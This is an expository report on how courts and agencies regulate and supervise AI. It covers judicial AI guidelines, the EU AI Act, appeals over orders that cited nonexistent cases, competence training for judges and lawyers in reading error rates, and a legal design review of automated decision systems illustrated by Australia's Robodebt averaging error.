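A tool is clearly drafting when the judge has already decided and asks it to explain her decision. For example, she might conclude that a motion fails because the notice was late, tell the tool so, and ask for three paragraphs explaining it. If she instead uploads both sides' briefs and asks for a proposed order, the tool has to pick a winner before it can write one. She can still reject the order, but she will read an argument for one side before she has formed a view. Many requests fall between the two. If a judge has settled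 the outcome but asks a tool to write the findings of fact, the tool chooses which evidence to mention, which is part of judging.

The New York policy limits how much drafting a judge can delegate to AI. It describes general-purpose AI programs as unsuitable for legal research and writing, even when the court system runs them privately. Yet three of the six products on the October 2025 approved list were such programs: Microsoft's Copilot Chat, the fuller Microsoft 365 Copilot and the free version of ChatGPT. The other three were a coding assistant, translation software and a set of services for building custom tools. The policy also mentions AI features within established legal research platforms, whose output users must verify, but no such platform was on the list.

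To protect confidentiality, users also may not upload any document filed in a court to a program outside the court system's control. This applies even to public documents, because a judge may later seal the record. A judge could not lawfully paste the parties' briefs into the free version of ChatGPT, for example. She must complete a training course before using any generative AI for court work.

The policy's definition of AI includes systems that make predictions and recommendations, but its detailed restrictions are almost all about generative AI. It gives a judge considering a risk score in a bail decision little guidance beyond the principle that AI must not replace human judgment.

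New South Wales has much stricter rules than New York. Its guidelines prohibit judges from using generative AI to formulate reasons, analyse evidence in preparation for a judgment, or edit or proofread a judgment. This is easier to follow than a rule that distinguishes drafting from judging, but it also prohibits harmless uses, such as correcting commas.

### Fictitious cases in court orders

In March 2026, a California appeal court considered the consequences of a judge signing an order that cites nonexistent cases. *In re Domestic Partnership of Campos and Munoz*, often called *Campos v. Munoz*, began when a man asked a San Diego family court for shared custody of a dog after he and his partner had separated. His former partner's lawyer, who was also her cousin, relied on two cases that did not exist as cited. A court commissioner, sitting as a temporary judge, refused the request and told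 the man's own lawyer to write the order. The lawyer's draft included both citations, and the commissioner signed it.

The man argued on appeal that an order based on invented law could not stand. In an opinion reprinted in the State Bar of California's *Is the Use of AI a Choice?*, the appeal court agreed that a court abuses its discretion if it relies in material part on fictional cases, even if it could have reached the same result by proper reasoning. But it affirmed the order because the man had forfeited the argument. His lawyer had drafted the order without checking the citations and never objected to them. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California Appeals Court Upholds Trial Court Order That Cited Hallucinated Cases* (2026) reports that the court also sanctioned the other side's lawyer $5,000 and reported her to the State Bar.

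In *Don't sign blind*, Barmann (2026), a supervising trial judge, reads the decision as making judges share responsibility for verifying the law they rely on. The opinion supports this reading, since the appeal judges called it imperative for both courts and parties to verify the citations in every order. But they did not discuss disciplining the commissioner. The court described its conclusion about abuse of discretion as a holding, but because the man lost through forfeiture, that conclusion was arguably unnecessary to the result, which could weaken it as precedent.

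The client said one of the cases came from an article on Reddit, and her lawyer conceded only that some of her false information may have come from AI tools. The decision does not concern a judge's use of AI. Eight days after the decision, the court added a note about California's existing rules. One court rule requires courts that permit generative AI to adopt policies under which judges and staff take reasonable steps to verify AI material. A separate standard, in effect since September 2025, recommends the same steps directly to judicial officers. The court noted that the standard, on its face, applies only when judges or their own staff use generative AI, but thought it equally important for judges who don't use AI to check the orders lawyers send them.

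In the California Court of Appeal case *H. C. v. Contreras* (2026), the losing side did object. A mother had applied for a domestic violence restraining order to protect her son from his father. The father's closing brief cited a nonexistent case and misstated the statute by treating fear of imminent serious injury as a requirement for abuse, when it is only one of four alternatives. The mother's lawyer pointed out both errors. The judge still copied the passage into her ruling almost word for word, including a missing space after a section symbol, and ignored a request for a formal statement explaining her decision. The appeal court applied *Campos*, reversed the ruling and ordered a different judge to take over. Its decision is unpublished, so other litigants generally cannot cite it.

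The judge in *Contreras* made this mistake without using AI. She adopted someone else's text without checking it, which is also the main danger with a machine-written draft. The machine draft is more dangerous in one respect, because the parties normally never see a judge's drafts, whereas the mother's lawyer had seen the father's brief and could warn the court.

### Guidance for courts

An individual judge can decline to rely on a score but usually cannot choose the supplier or arrange a test on local cases. The court, or the ministry that runs it, has to do both, and most international guidance on how to do so is advisory.

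The senior judiciary in England and Wales has written separate documents for judges and for the people who adopt AI tools on their behalf. Its guidance for judicial office holders, last updated in October 2025, says judges are personally responsible for material produced in their name. The guidance says AI may be useful for summarising text but advises against using it for legal research or analysis. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, dated 9 October 2026, guides senior judges who work with the courts service and the Ministry of Justice on adopting AI. In it, the judiciary promises "strict safeguards and robust testing" and addresses training, pilots, governance and transparency.

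Neither English document is legislation, so a litigant who discovers that a judge ignored the guidance would need an ordinary ground of appeal, such as an unfair hearing or inadequate reasons. The position statement is more useful before a system is adopted, because a judge or official who thinks a pilot has not been tested properly can hold the institution to its promise.

CEPEJ's *Guidelines on the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Courts* (2025) give court authorities and judicial professionals more detailed advice on adoption. A court should first identify the problem, then compare conventional software with AI and choose the least risky suitable option. It should assess risks in advance, start with a pilot, measure the results and be able to undo the change. AI output should never bind a judge, everyone should have effective access to a human judge, and courts should be open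 about using generative AI to draft decisions. CEPEJ also wants states to be liable for damage the systems cause.

CEPEJ cannot enforce this advice, although many of its points draw on the European Convention on Human Rights, which binds the Council of Europe's member states. CEPEJ recommends customised, secure tools under public control, but some courts already use off-the-shelf products. In October 2025, CEPEJ surveyed members of its network in 43 states, and 33 replied. Of the 46 percent who confirmed that their courts used generative AI, 74 percent mentioned off-the-shelf products such as Copilot or ChatGPT, and 52 percent mentioned customised ones. Nobody reported using generative AI to estimate legal outcomes numerically.

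UNESCO's final guidelines, published in December 2025, are also advisory. They set out fifteen principles for courts and individual judges, including proportionality, auditability, human oversight and the ability to contest a decision. The Victorian Law Reform Commission quotes an unusually concrete instruction from an earlier draft, that a judge who used a chatbot's text in a ruling should put it in quotation marks and cite it. This would let the parties see which words came from the chatbot, but not whether it had influenced the judge's thinking.

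The Victorian commission advises an Australian state government and cannot make rules for judges. It recommends that the state's chief justice consider issuing public guidelines for all judicial officers, which would ban the use of AI for judicial decision-making but not for supportive tasks. The Supreme Court of Victoria had told the commission that it had no plans for such guidelines and expected to deal with many of the issues case by case. That approach suits disputes that reach a judge in open court but works poorly for AI use in chambers, because the parties have no way of noticing it.

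The commission's comparison of guidelines from around the world finds wide agreement that judges may not delegate decisions to AI. Brazil's resolution and a court policy in Kerala, India, contain similar rules. There is wide agreement partly because the ban is general, and it doesn't settle whether a judge may ask AI for a draft with the outcome left open.

Courts disagree more openly about whether judges should disclose their use of AI. Colombian courts must reveal whether, how and with which tools they used AI in a decision. California asks judicial officers to consider disclosure when AI creates content for the public. English guidance does not generally require judges to describe their preparatory work, and New Zealand's does not require them to disclose chatbot use. The commission also lists Canada among the places that require disclosure and Illinois among those that do not, but the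 passages it quotes support neither claim. The Canadian passage is a promise of public consultation before a court uses AI in its judgments, and the Illinois passage is about pleadings, which parties write.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act is binding in every EU member state. It calls the supplier of a system a "provider" and the body using it a "deployer", and a court that builds its own system can be both. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, including systems intended to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to a concrete set of facts. Legislators included these systems because their errors, bias and opacity could damage the rule of law and people's rights to a fair trial and an effective remedy.

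This entry does not cover purely ancillary administrative tools. The Act's explanatory recitals give the examples of anonymising judgments and communication between staff. Article 6 also exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs a narrow procedural task, improves work a person has already finished, or does only preparatory work. A provider that relies on this exemption must document its reasoning. Software that sorts incoming documents by type would probably qualify. A tool that summarises witness statements for the judge is harder to classify. Its provider may call the work preparatory, but a summary that omits an alibi can change the outcome. CEPEJ goes further than the Act and avoids this difficulty by recommending stringent requirements for any support to adjudication.

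A listed system that profiles individuals is always high-risk, so a reoffending score for judges would not qualify for the exemption. Article 5 prohibits such a score altogether if it rests solely on profiling a person or assessing their personality traits. CEPEJ's guidelines shorten this to "risk assessment systems for predicting criminal offences" in their list of prohibited practices, which makes the ban sound broader than it is.

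High-risk status depends on what the provider intends a system to do, so a general chatbot does not become high-risk just because it could answer a legal question. But under Article 25, an organisation takes on the provider's obligations if it changes a general system's purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk. A court that officially adopts a chatbot to analyse evidence could therefore become responsible for technical documentation and testing that it has no means to carry out.

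Four articles matter most to courts:

- **Article 4** originally required providers and deployers to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that staff who work with AI understand it well enough. It covers all AI systems, not only high-risk ones.
- **Article 14** requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. The article names automation bias as something they must be able to remain aware of.
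- **Article 26** requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions and to give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must monitor the system, suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a risk, and keep its logs for at least six months. If it helps make decisions about people, they must tell those people.
- **Article 27** requires public bodies to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use most high-risk systems. The assessment covers who is affected, the likely harms, the arrangements for human oversight and what happens if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. The body must notify the regulator of the results.

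Courts may find "support" the hardest requirement of Article 26 to meet. A judge already has the authority to disregard a score, but she may have only ten minutes for each bail hearing and no information about how often the score is wrong. The six-month minimum for keeping logs is also short for litigation because an appeal can easily take longer, so a court should set a longer period.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law of 2026, postponed the duties for Annex III systems, including those in Articles 14, 26 and 27, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Article 4 and the prohibitions in Article 5 began to apply in February 2025. In its proposal for the Omnibus, the European Commission sought to replace the Article 4 duty with one requiring the Commission and the member states to encourage training, so a court's lawyer should check the current text before advising that the court must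 train its staff.

Enforcement against courts will be weaker than against companies. Each member state decides how far regulators may fine public bodies, and regulators may not interfere with courts acting in their judicial capacity. A regulator could therefore ask a court for its impact assessment, but it could not tell a judge how much weight to give an algorithm's output in a particular case.

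## The competence each role needs and how it is taught

Conduct rules require lawyers and judges to be competent, but they don't specify what a competent person should be able to do with a supplier's test report. For this work, it makes more sense to define competence by tasks than by subjects studied. A judge who has attended a lecture on neural networks may still be unable to say how often her court's bail score is wrong. Judges can check the score without that training by asking the pretrial office how many of the people it flagged last year were released, and how many of those missed a hearing.

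Baker and Hobart (2025), two law professors at Syracuse University, take a similar view of what American judges need in *Reference Guide on Artificial Intelligence*. They think judges have to know which questions to ask, but don't have to be coders. For example, a judge should know that bad data make a system less accurate, even if she couldn't label training data herself.

The table below gives each role two questions and, for each question, an answer that should worry the person who asked. A worrying answer is a reason to keep asking, not proof that the system is bad.

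| Role | Questions to ask | Answers that should worry |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding judge | What outcome does the score predict, and how often is a flag right in this court? Which facts about this person went into it? | "It measures risk." "We only receive the final number." |
| Head of court | Who tested it on our own cases? What result would make us switch it off? | "The supplier did all the testing." "Nobody has complained." |
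| Government lawyer | Where does the code apply each exception in the statute? Does the contract give us the test results and logs? | "The programmers worked from a summary." "We can request them if someone sues." |
| Supplier's lawyer | Which test produced the figure in our bid, and what did the other tests find? Which uses have we told buyers to avoid? | "We chose the best run." "It works anywhere." |
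| Litigator | Did software score, rank or summarise my client's case? On whom did anyone test it, and what counted as a right answer? | "An official made the decision." "That is a trade secret." |
| Law teacher | Can my students work out from a table of results how many flags are wrong? Can they find an error I have planted in an AI draft? | "They liked the session." "They all knew the definitions." |

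Some of the worrying answers may be true. If nobody has complained, it may be because the people affected don't know the software exists. An official may indeed have made the decision, but after reading a score that counsel has never seen.

The roles also need different depths of knowledge. A judge deciding a bail application can't commission a test of the system, so she needs to be able to read the results of existing tests. The head of her court can commission tests and has to know what to ask for. The supplier's lawyer can do a great deal without knowing any statistics if she traces every number in a bid to its source document.

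### An exercise: "95 percent accurate"

A supplier offers a benefits agency a fraud score and says it is 95 percent accurate. The agency believes about 5 percent of its claimants commit fraud, so among 2,000 claimants it expects 100 who have committed fraud and 1,900 who have not. How many of the 100 will the score find, and how many of the 1,900 will it wrongly flag?

The supplier's accuracy figure doesn't show what kinds of mistakes a system makes, and these can differ greatly. All three systems in this table are 95 percent accurate, so each makes 100 mistakes among 2,000 people.

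| System | Fraud cases found | Fraud cases missed | Honest people flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags nobody | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Flags 20 people | 10 | 90 | 10 |
| Flags 190 people | 95 | 5 | 95 |

The first system is no different from having no system. The other two both get half their flags wrong, because the total number of mistakes equals the number of people who committed fraud. Each fraud case a system finds removes one mistake, so the system must also flag one honest person to bring the total back up to 100. The agency can therefore work out that half of any flags will be wrong, but it can't tell whether the score will find 10 cases of fraud or 95.

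It should also ask who was in the supplier's test. Suppose the supplier used 1,000 known fraud cases and 1,000 honest claimants, and the score classified 95 percent of each group correctly. It flagged 950 people who had committed fraud and 50 who hadn't, so 95 percent of its flags were right. If the agency runs the same score on its own claimants, the supplier's claim of 95 percent accuracy is still true, but only half of the flags are right, as the bottom row of the table shows.

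A student who has understood the exercise will ask the supplier how many people the score flagged, how many of those flags were correct, how many cases it missed and what share of the people tested had committed fraud. She should then ask how the supplier knew who had committed fraud. If the supplier counted everyone whose payments an official had stopped as having committed fraud, the score may repeat officials' mistakes, and the table won't show this.

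Students count people in the exercise instead of multiplying percentages because they seem to learn better that way. In *How to teach Bayesian reasoning*, Steib, Büchter and colleagues compared four short courses in this kind of calculation with 515 law and medical students. One course taught whole-number counts alone, and two combined counts with a diagram. The fourth taught the probability tree familiar from school, and a control group had no course. The researchers tested everyone before and after the teaching and again later.

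The most effective course taught students to replace percentages with counts and arrange them in a double tree. In the example in LMU's *Probability training preventing errors of reasoning in medicine and law*, "2 percent" becomes 1,998 people out of 99,900. The double tree divides a group by who has the condition and then by test result, and rejoins the branches to show the total number of positive results. The tree diagram taught in schools helped only students who were already unusually good at mathematics. The students were solving problems like those they had practised, so the trial is good evidence that lawyers can learn the calculation, but weaker evidence that they will think of it when a salesperson mentions accuracy.

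### CEPEJ's curriculum for judges

CEPEJ adopted its Model Technology Curriculum for Judges, document CEPEJ(2026)8, in June 2026. National training institutes may copy it, adapt it or ignore it. It consists of four programmes:

- **Basic knowledge** covers digital court tools, data protection, access to justice and a first introduction to AI. As many judges as possible should take it.
- **Intermediate knowledge** covers the security of data and systems.
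- **Advanced knowledge** is about AI.
- **Leadership in digital justice** is for heads of courts.

Judges who finish the advanced programme can continue with specialised modules, which prepare them to train colleagues or advise on new tools.

The advanced programme has five sub-modules. The first, on technical knowledge for jurists, explains how a system learns from data. It also introduces error, uncertainty and the conditions that make a system less reliable, such as poor data or use in the wrong setting. The second surveys legislation, human-rights case law and the tools courts already use. The remaining three cover judicial reasoning, evidence and legal research.

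Only the first sub-module is mainly about what a supervisor needs to know. The sub-modules on reasoning and research largely concern the judge's own use of language models and databases, and the one on evidence prepares her to assess evidence the parties present. The programme aims to teach judges to recognise bias and understand its sources, but its list of contents does not include false positives, base rates, cut-offs or what to measure once a system is in use. A judge could complete the programme knowing that a bail score may be biased, but not which figures to request to check.

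The gap matters more for heads of courts, who decide what their courts test. CEPEJ says they should learn skills in "testing criteria" and "output control practices", which they need, but the contents of their module are the regulatory framework, the state of digital justice, management tools, performance measurement and leading change. The curriculum mostly trains careful users. The specialised modules come closest to training supervisors, since they include high-risk systems, pilot projects and the evaluation of new technology, but a judge reaches them only after the advanced programme.

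Some national courses in its annex offer more. Spain's Judicial School has a 13-module course, with one module on judicial oversight of public algorithms and another that includes assessing effects on fundamental rights. France's National School for the Judiciary runs 13 days of training for judges, court clerks and justice ministry officials together, with a module on leading a large project. Training these professions together is sensible because they will later have to agree on whether a tool is good enough.

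The annex also contains case studies. In one, a court introduces a tool that predicts flight risk, and after several months people worry that it recommends denying bail too often for certain groups. Participants discuss where the bias might come from, what the judge's role is and how to make the tool fairer. They receive no figures, so they can't tell whether the worry is justified. A trainer could fix this with two small tables, one for each group, showing how many people the tool flagged and how many of those released missed a hearing.

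A workshop held in Paris in February 2026 was more demanding. Several AI systems had to apply maintenance law to the case of a child whose parents lived in different EU countries, while a group of judges worked through the same case. The judges then compared the results. This resembles a validation test, although one case isn't enough to measure how often a system is wrong.

Judges who teach alongside computer scientists should ideally have taken part in pilots or special courses. CEPEJ wants judges to teach partly because participants are more likely to believe a colleague about a field they may distrust. It also recommends joint workshops for the judges and computer scientists who teach.

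Assessment is the weakest part of the curriculum. The basic programme ends with short quizzes, practical exercises and a group project, but the other programmes list no assessment. The curriculum makes a general recommendation to simulate incidents, such as an AI failure or a biased answer, and have peers and a specialist trainer assess how participants respond. However, the advanced programme does not require judges to show that they can tell a good test report from a bad one before they join the proposed expert panels.

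The curriculum's example of good practice in measuring learning comes from the European Judicial Training Network, which asks participants the same multiple-choice questions at the start and end of a course. Of the eleven sample questions, five are about opinions or habits, such as whether the participant uses generative AI, and the other six are mostly about data protection and legal concepts. A judge could answer all eleven well without being able to do the exercise above.

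### The Reference Manual and the UNESCO–Oxford course

American federal judges can find similar teaching in Baker and Hobart's guide to AI, a new chapter in the *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence, Fourth Edition* (Kagan, Kaye and colleagues, 2025). The edition appeared on 31 December 2025. The Federal Judicial Center, the federal courts' research and education agency, produces the manual with the National Academies and distributes printed copies to the federal judiciary.

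The guide is written largely for judges who must decide whether to admit AI evidence, but it also treats them as possible users of risk scores. Baker and Hobart suggest that a judge ask what purpose a score was designed and tested for, and whether the court is using it for that purpose. For example, a judge might ask why a score built to predict flight is being used at sentencing. They also want the judge to ask whether error rates differ between racial or other groups, whether the system performs as well in real use as it did in testing, and whether anyone keeps measuring its false positives and false negatives. Someone supervising a system needs to ask these questions, and the guide covers them better than the CEPEJ curriculum does. It also advises that if the party offering a system can't answer them, the judge may well be sceptical of it.

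The guide has practical drawbacks. Its questions on bias alone fill nineteen bullet points, several of which contain four or five questions each, and a judge with ten minutes for a bail hearing needs to know which two to ask first. The questions about false positives and false negatives are correct, but the exercise shows that the judge also needs the base rate to work out how often a flag is right. The account of language models relies heavily on ChatGPT and GPT-4, which date from 2022 and 2023. Baker and Hobart warned that the field would change before the guide went to print.

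After surveying judicial operators, UNESCO built a course with the University of Oxford. According to EuroDIG's *Legal Professionals Navigating E-learning and AI* (2026), the English version was due on 27 April 2026, with French and Spanish to follow in June. Digital Watch's *UNESCO and Oxford University launch global AI course for courts* describes the course as free, open to people anywhere and certified by Oxford. Participants learn to assess algorithmic outputs and manage the risk of bias. They also receive an "AI and Rule of Law Checklist" for examining systems and their outputs, including outputs offered as evidence.

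That gives supervision a more central place than most courses for judges do. But a certificate from a free online course shows only that someone finished it, so a head of court choosing members for a purchasing committee should still give candidates a supplier's report and ask them what it leaves out.

In-person courses reach far fewer people. UNDP's *Strengthening Judicial Capacity on the Ethical and Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes three days of training in Bangkok for 27 judges from 13 Asia-Pacific countries. One speaker, the Thai law lecturer Peerapat Chokesuwattanaskul, asked why we should call a pattern biased if it reflects reality, and answered that even an accurate correlation can reinforce discrimination. The question suits a class because more accurate measurement can't settle it. UNDP reports the discussions but no test of what the judges learned.

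### What law schools require

The best recent count of AI teaching in American law schools comes from an archive built by Andrew Perlman, the dean of Suffolk University Law School. LawNext's *New site from Suffolk Law Dean Andrew Perlman catalogs AI policies* (2026) reports that on 2 August 2026 the archive covered 128 of the country's 196 law schools, and listed 26 with mandatory teaching on AI and 66 with optional courses or programmes. If the archive missed no school with mandatory teaching, those 26 are about 13 percent of all American law schools.

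These numbers are approximate. Perlman used ChatGPT to find many of the documents and help draft the summaries, and he has not checked every entry. LawNext then used another AI model, Claude, to help analyse the spreadsheet. A school missing from a category may still have a requirement, and some of the listed requirements had not yet started.

Mandatory AI teaching varies widely between law schools. Ohio State requires all first-year students to take three workshops, while Texas has set AI learning objectives for all three years of the degree. Case Western Reserve introduced a compulsory certification for first-year students in February 2025. A year later, it also began requiring every first-year student to design and build a legal technology product, according to National Law Review's *Case Western Reserve University Becomes First Law School to Require Every 1L* (2026). Building even a simple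 tool could teach students how many choices a developer makes without consulting anyone, if the teacher asks them to defend the choices they made.

Most of the teaching is about using AI in legal practice. Starting with the class of 2029, UC Law SF (2026), a law school in San Francisco, will require a course in using AI for research, drafting and workflow design. Bloomberg Government's *AI Legal Education Pushes Skills, Clinics, and Healthy Skepticism* describes legal writing courses that cover invented citations and professional responsibility courses that discuss confidentiality, supervision and the duty to verify. This teaching prepares students for the new rules on court filings, but it does much less to prepare a graduate whose first job is at a benefits agency that is about to buy a fraud score.

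Grading policies may also make it harder to teach students to check AI output. LawNext found that, of the 58 schools with a catalogued policy on graded work, most prohibit AI unless the teacher permits it. There are good reasons for this, but a student who never submits AI-assisted work may never be graded on whether she caught the AI's mistakes. A teacher can still test this skill by handing out an AI-written memo in a supervised exam and grading students on the errors they find.

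Many law students doubt that their schools are preparing them to use AI. The Thomson Reuters Institute's *2026 Law Student Pulse Survey* (2026) found that almost six in ten used AI several times a week for academic work, much of it self-taught, and that 32 percent said their school did not give them the AI skills they would need. According to ABA Journal's *Students say law school isn't prepping them to use AI in practice* (2026), 1,874 students answered in April 2026, and only 30 percent of those in their third year thought their school was preparing them for AI in practice. Thomson Reuters sells AI tools to lawyers, so it has an interest in this subject. The survey also relies on students' own sense of how prepared they are, which may well be lower among those who have learned how these systems fail.

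### Trials of training

In the largest relevant experiment, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026, *Courts of Tomorrow*) randomly divided 1,559 trial judges from 118 courts in Pakistan into three groups. The first group received JudgeGPT, an AI assistant built for Pakistan's trial courts, with training tailored to it. The second received access to AI and a general course on technology and law. The third took a general course without access to AI.

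The Decoder's *An AI system helped Pakistani judges clear massive backlogs* reports that JudgeGPT searches a database of about 128,000 rulings and 943 laws, selects ten passages and writes an answer with citations. Only about a quarter of the judges had used a language model before. Ash (2025), in an earlier account of the project in *Courts of Tomorrow*, described a tailored nine-hour course that covered what the tool could and could not do.

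Training had a large effect on use. Telkom University's *Pakistani judges give their verdict on JudgeGPT* (2026) reports that judges who took the tailored course logged in 56 times and sent 212 prompts on average, compared with 10 logins and 25 prompts for those who took the general course. The article also reports a 6.3 percent increase in cases resolved. It converts this into 38.5 extra cases a month for each trained judge, which looks like a mistake because it implies that a judge was already resolving about 600 cases a month. The article also gives 38.5 as the number of dollars saved for each dollar spent.

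The comparison between the first two groups is the useful one for course designers. If both had access to AI, nine hours of training on a particular tool increased judges' use of it far more than a general course did. But logins and resolved cases don't show whether a judge would notice that JudgeGPT had misread a ruling, since a judge who trusts the tool too much would also log in often and finish quickly. The judges had also volunteered for the study, and colleagues who didn't might respond differently.

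Experiments with law students have mostly varied the tool rather than the training. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reviews several of them. In one, 59 students worked much faster on drafting tasks with GPT-4, with little change in the quality of their work. In another, with 206 students, software that highlighted the important parts of a complaint cut the time needed by 30 percent without a measurable loss of quality, while summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality. The paper's own trial tested an assistant that shows highlights and citations to people reviewing default judgments in debt cases, and found that it made them faster and more accurate. A court that wants people to catch more errors might therefore achieve more by changing what they see on the screen than by sending them on a course, although none of these experiments compared the two.

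Evidence on older kinds of scientific training is not much more reassuring. Garrett, Gardner and colleagues (2021), in *Judges & Forensic Science Education*, surveyed 164 judges from 39 states who had attended programmes at the National Judicial College, and noted that nobody knew how effective additional training was. In an earlier experiment on expert evidence, judges with scientific training were better than others at spotting a study with a confound (another factor that could explain the result), but no better at spotting a missing control group.

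No widely known trial has randomly assigned judges or law students to a course on supervising a risk score and then counted how many faults they found in one. Such a trial would not be hard to run. A judicial college could give half its participants the course first, test everyone on a supplier's report with six planted faults, and repeat the test six months later with a different report.

### Learning statistics or calling an expert

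People disagree about how much technical knowledge lawyers need. CEPEJ calls on legal professionals to develop "robust technical expertise", including prompt engineering and an in-depth understanding of how AI systems operate. Baker and Hobart think lawyers only need to ask good questions, with experts supplying the rest. Shope similarly argues that competence can consist of knowing one's limits and seeking help.

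One argument for relying on experts is that a family lawyer may encounter only one risk score in five years and will have forgotten the formulas by then. Another is that systems change quickly, so detailed knowledge of one model goes out of date. A lawyer who knows a little statistics may also become overconfident and argue with an expert who is right.

Someone still has to choose the expert and judge what she says. Hans and Saks (2018), in *Improving Judge & Jury Evaluation of Scientific Evidence*, call the expert witness's role a paradox because judges and jurors need help with matters they don't understand, yet judges are supposed to keep out misleading experts and may not be able to tell sound testimony from unsound. When two statisticians disagree about a bail score, a judge who understands neither of them is likely to be swayed by their credentials or manner.

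An expert may also answer only the question she is asked. If a government lawyer asks a statistician whether a fraud score is accurate, the statistician may correctly say yes without mentioning that half of its flags are wrong.

Every lawyer or judge who deals with these systems needs a basic understanding of error, even if they can call an expert. They should be able to fill in a table like the one in the exercise, distinguish the false positive rate from the share of flags that are wrong, and ask who was in the test and what counted as a correct answer. They should also remember that the cut-off is a policy decision, which a statistician has no special authority to make. None of this requires writing code or calculating a confidence interval, and the trial by Steib and colleagues suggests that law students can learn the arithmetic.

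She should bring in an expert when the figures themselves are in doubt, for example when the court detained the people the score flagged, so nobody knows whether they would have returned, or when an apparent difference between two groups rests on a handful of cases. She also needs an expert when somebody has to read the source code or rerun a test. Baker and Hobart suggest checking whether the expert can explain what the system learned to identify, how it was validated and what its error rates are. A witness who can't may not be qualified to discuss that system.

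Judges have less freedom than lawyers to seek expert help, because they may not consult a statistician privately about a pending case. An American federal judge can openly appoint an expert, whom both sides can then question, but few judges will do this for a routine bail hearing. For lawyers, the obstacle is usually money. An agency can ask its own analysts, but a legal aid lawyer may have no budget for an expert until she persuades someone that the case is worth the cost. To do that, she has to read the supplier's figures herself and point out what is wrong with them.

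## Reviewing a system's design before it is built

A lawyer can find many faults in a system before there are any accuracy figures. Early in a project, somebody decides which data the system will use, what it will do when data are missing and who will have to prove what. These choices have legal consequences even if the code is flawless. They are also easy to change before the system is built. Once an agency has trained its staff and promised savings to the finance ministry, changing them may mean admitting that thousands of past decisions were wrong.

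The review should start with whether the agency has the legal power to take the actions the system would automate, because refining the design is pointless if it doesn't. Robodebt, Australia's automated debt calculation scheme, went wrong at almost every step.

### Robodebt's averaging error

Australia's Department of Human Services paid benefits, while the Department of Social Services was responsible for the policy and legislation behind them. From 2015, Human Services used software to look for recipients who had earned more than they reported. Recipients reported their earnings every fortnight, but the department checked them against annual totals from the tax office. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), a report on six people involved in the scheme, explains that the software spread each annual total evenly over the year's fortnights and compared the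 result with the reported earnings. The department invited recipients to disprove any difference and demanded repayment if they didn't.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$150 a fortnight. A woman earns A$1,800 in each of 13 fortnights and claims no benefit. She then loses her job and receives the benefit for 13 fortnights, correctly reporting no earnings.

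| | While working | While on benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Fortnights | 13 | 13 |
| Actual earnings per fortnight | A$1,800 | A$0 |
| Earnings the system assumes | A$900 | A$900 |
| Overpayment the system infers per fortnight | None, as she received no benefit | A$375 |

She earned A$23,400 over the year, an average of A$900 a fortnight. For each fortnight she was on benefit, the system treats A$900 as undeclared income and calculates an overpayment of A$375, half of the A$750 above the threshold. Over 13 fortnights, this produces a debt of A$4,875, although she owes nothing.

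Income averaging gives a correct result for someone who earned A$900 every fortnight, so a test on people with steady jobs would not reveal the fault. The fault mainly affects people with casual or seasonal work, who often move on and off benefits. In late 2014, Human Services' own analysis of 866,857 matched records showed that averaging increased debts by about 13 percent. The New Daily (2023) reports that the government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people.

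### Finding the legal power

Before automating a decision, an official has to ask whether the law allows it. Lord Sales, a justice of the UK Supreme Court, calls this the fundamental question in *AI and Public Law* (Sales, 2025), a lecture to British government lawyers. In English law, civil servants can usually take decisions in their minister's name, but he warns against assuming that this principle extends to software. The problem is smaller when software only assists an official who makes the decision herself.

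An agency without express authority to automate a decision can ask the legislature for it or rely on the existing statute. Legislation is slow, and courts often interpret old statutes to cover new circumstances, so relying on the existing statute may be reasonable. But if a court finds that the statute doesn't authorize the system, every decision the system has made may be open to challenge. The case for waiting for legislation is strongest when the software will take away money or liberty without an official reviewing the file.

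Legal authority to automate a decision doesn't override the rules for making it. Australian social security law allowed the head of the department to use computer programs to make decisions, but it required officials to assess earnings fortnight by fortnight. A lawyer can catch a design that doesn't meet such a requirement by writing out each element of the statutory test and asking the designers which data and which formula will establish it.

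### Listing where code replaces discretion

Next, the lawyer goes through the specification and lists every point where code will do what an official used to decide. Some are easy to see. If the statute lets an official waive a debt in special circumstances and the specification has no field for them, the software removes that discretion. Others are harder to spot because they look like technical settings.

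*How do 'technical' design-choices made when building algorithmic decision-making tools* (Yeung and Harkens, 2023) describes HART, a risk tool that custody officers in Durham, England, used until recently. It classed people as high risk if it predicted that they would commit a violent offence within two years, moderate if it predicted only other offences, and low if it predicted none. Only people in the moderate class could join a programme that let them avoid prosecution by keeping to a four-month contract. Labelling an offence as violent or non-violent therefore helped determine who got a criminal record.

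Yeung and Harkens argue that developers conventionally treat the legal setting as irrelevant to their task. They therefore want lawyers to work with developers throughout the project, and agencies to abandon any tool they can't show to be lawful. Their study relies largely on public documents, so it gives stronger evidence of the legal effects of developers' choices than of what developers were thinking.

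At each point on the list, the agency can fix a rule in code or leave the decision to an official. A fixed rule treats similar people alike, which hundreds of officials working separately cannot guarantee. Lord Sales notes that courts increasingly see value in consistent policies. However, English law forbids officials with discretion from applying a policy so rigidly that they refuse to consider exceptions. Lord Sales also thinks AI is currently poorly suited to judgments such as whether someone is of good character.

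A common compromise is for software to flag unusual cases for an official. This works only if officials have the time and authority to depart from the rule. The lawyer should record who chose each rule, under what authority, and how an official can make an exception.

### Who has to prove what

Under Robodebt, Human Services started from an inference and left the recipient to disprove it. One argument for this was that people generally know where they worked and when. The department considered its traditional reviews, in which staff gathered information from recipients and third parties, too labour-intensive to clear the backlog. An early draft of the plan estimated savings and debts of A$1.2 billion.

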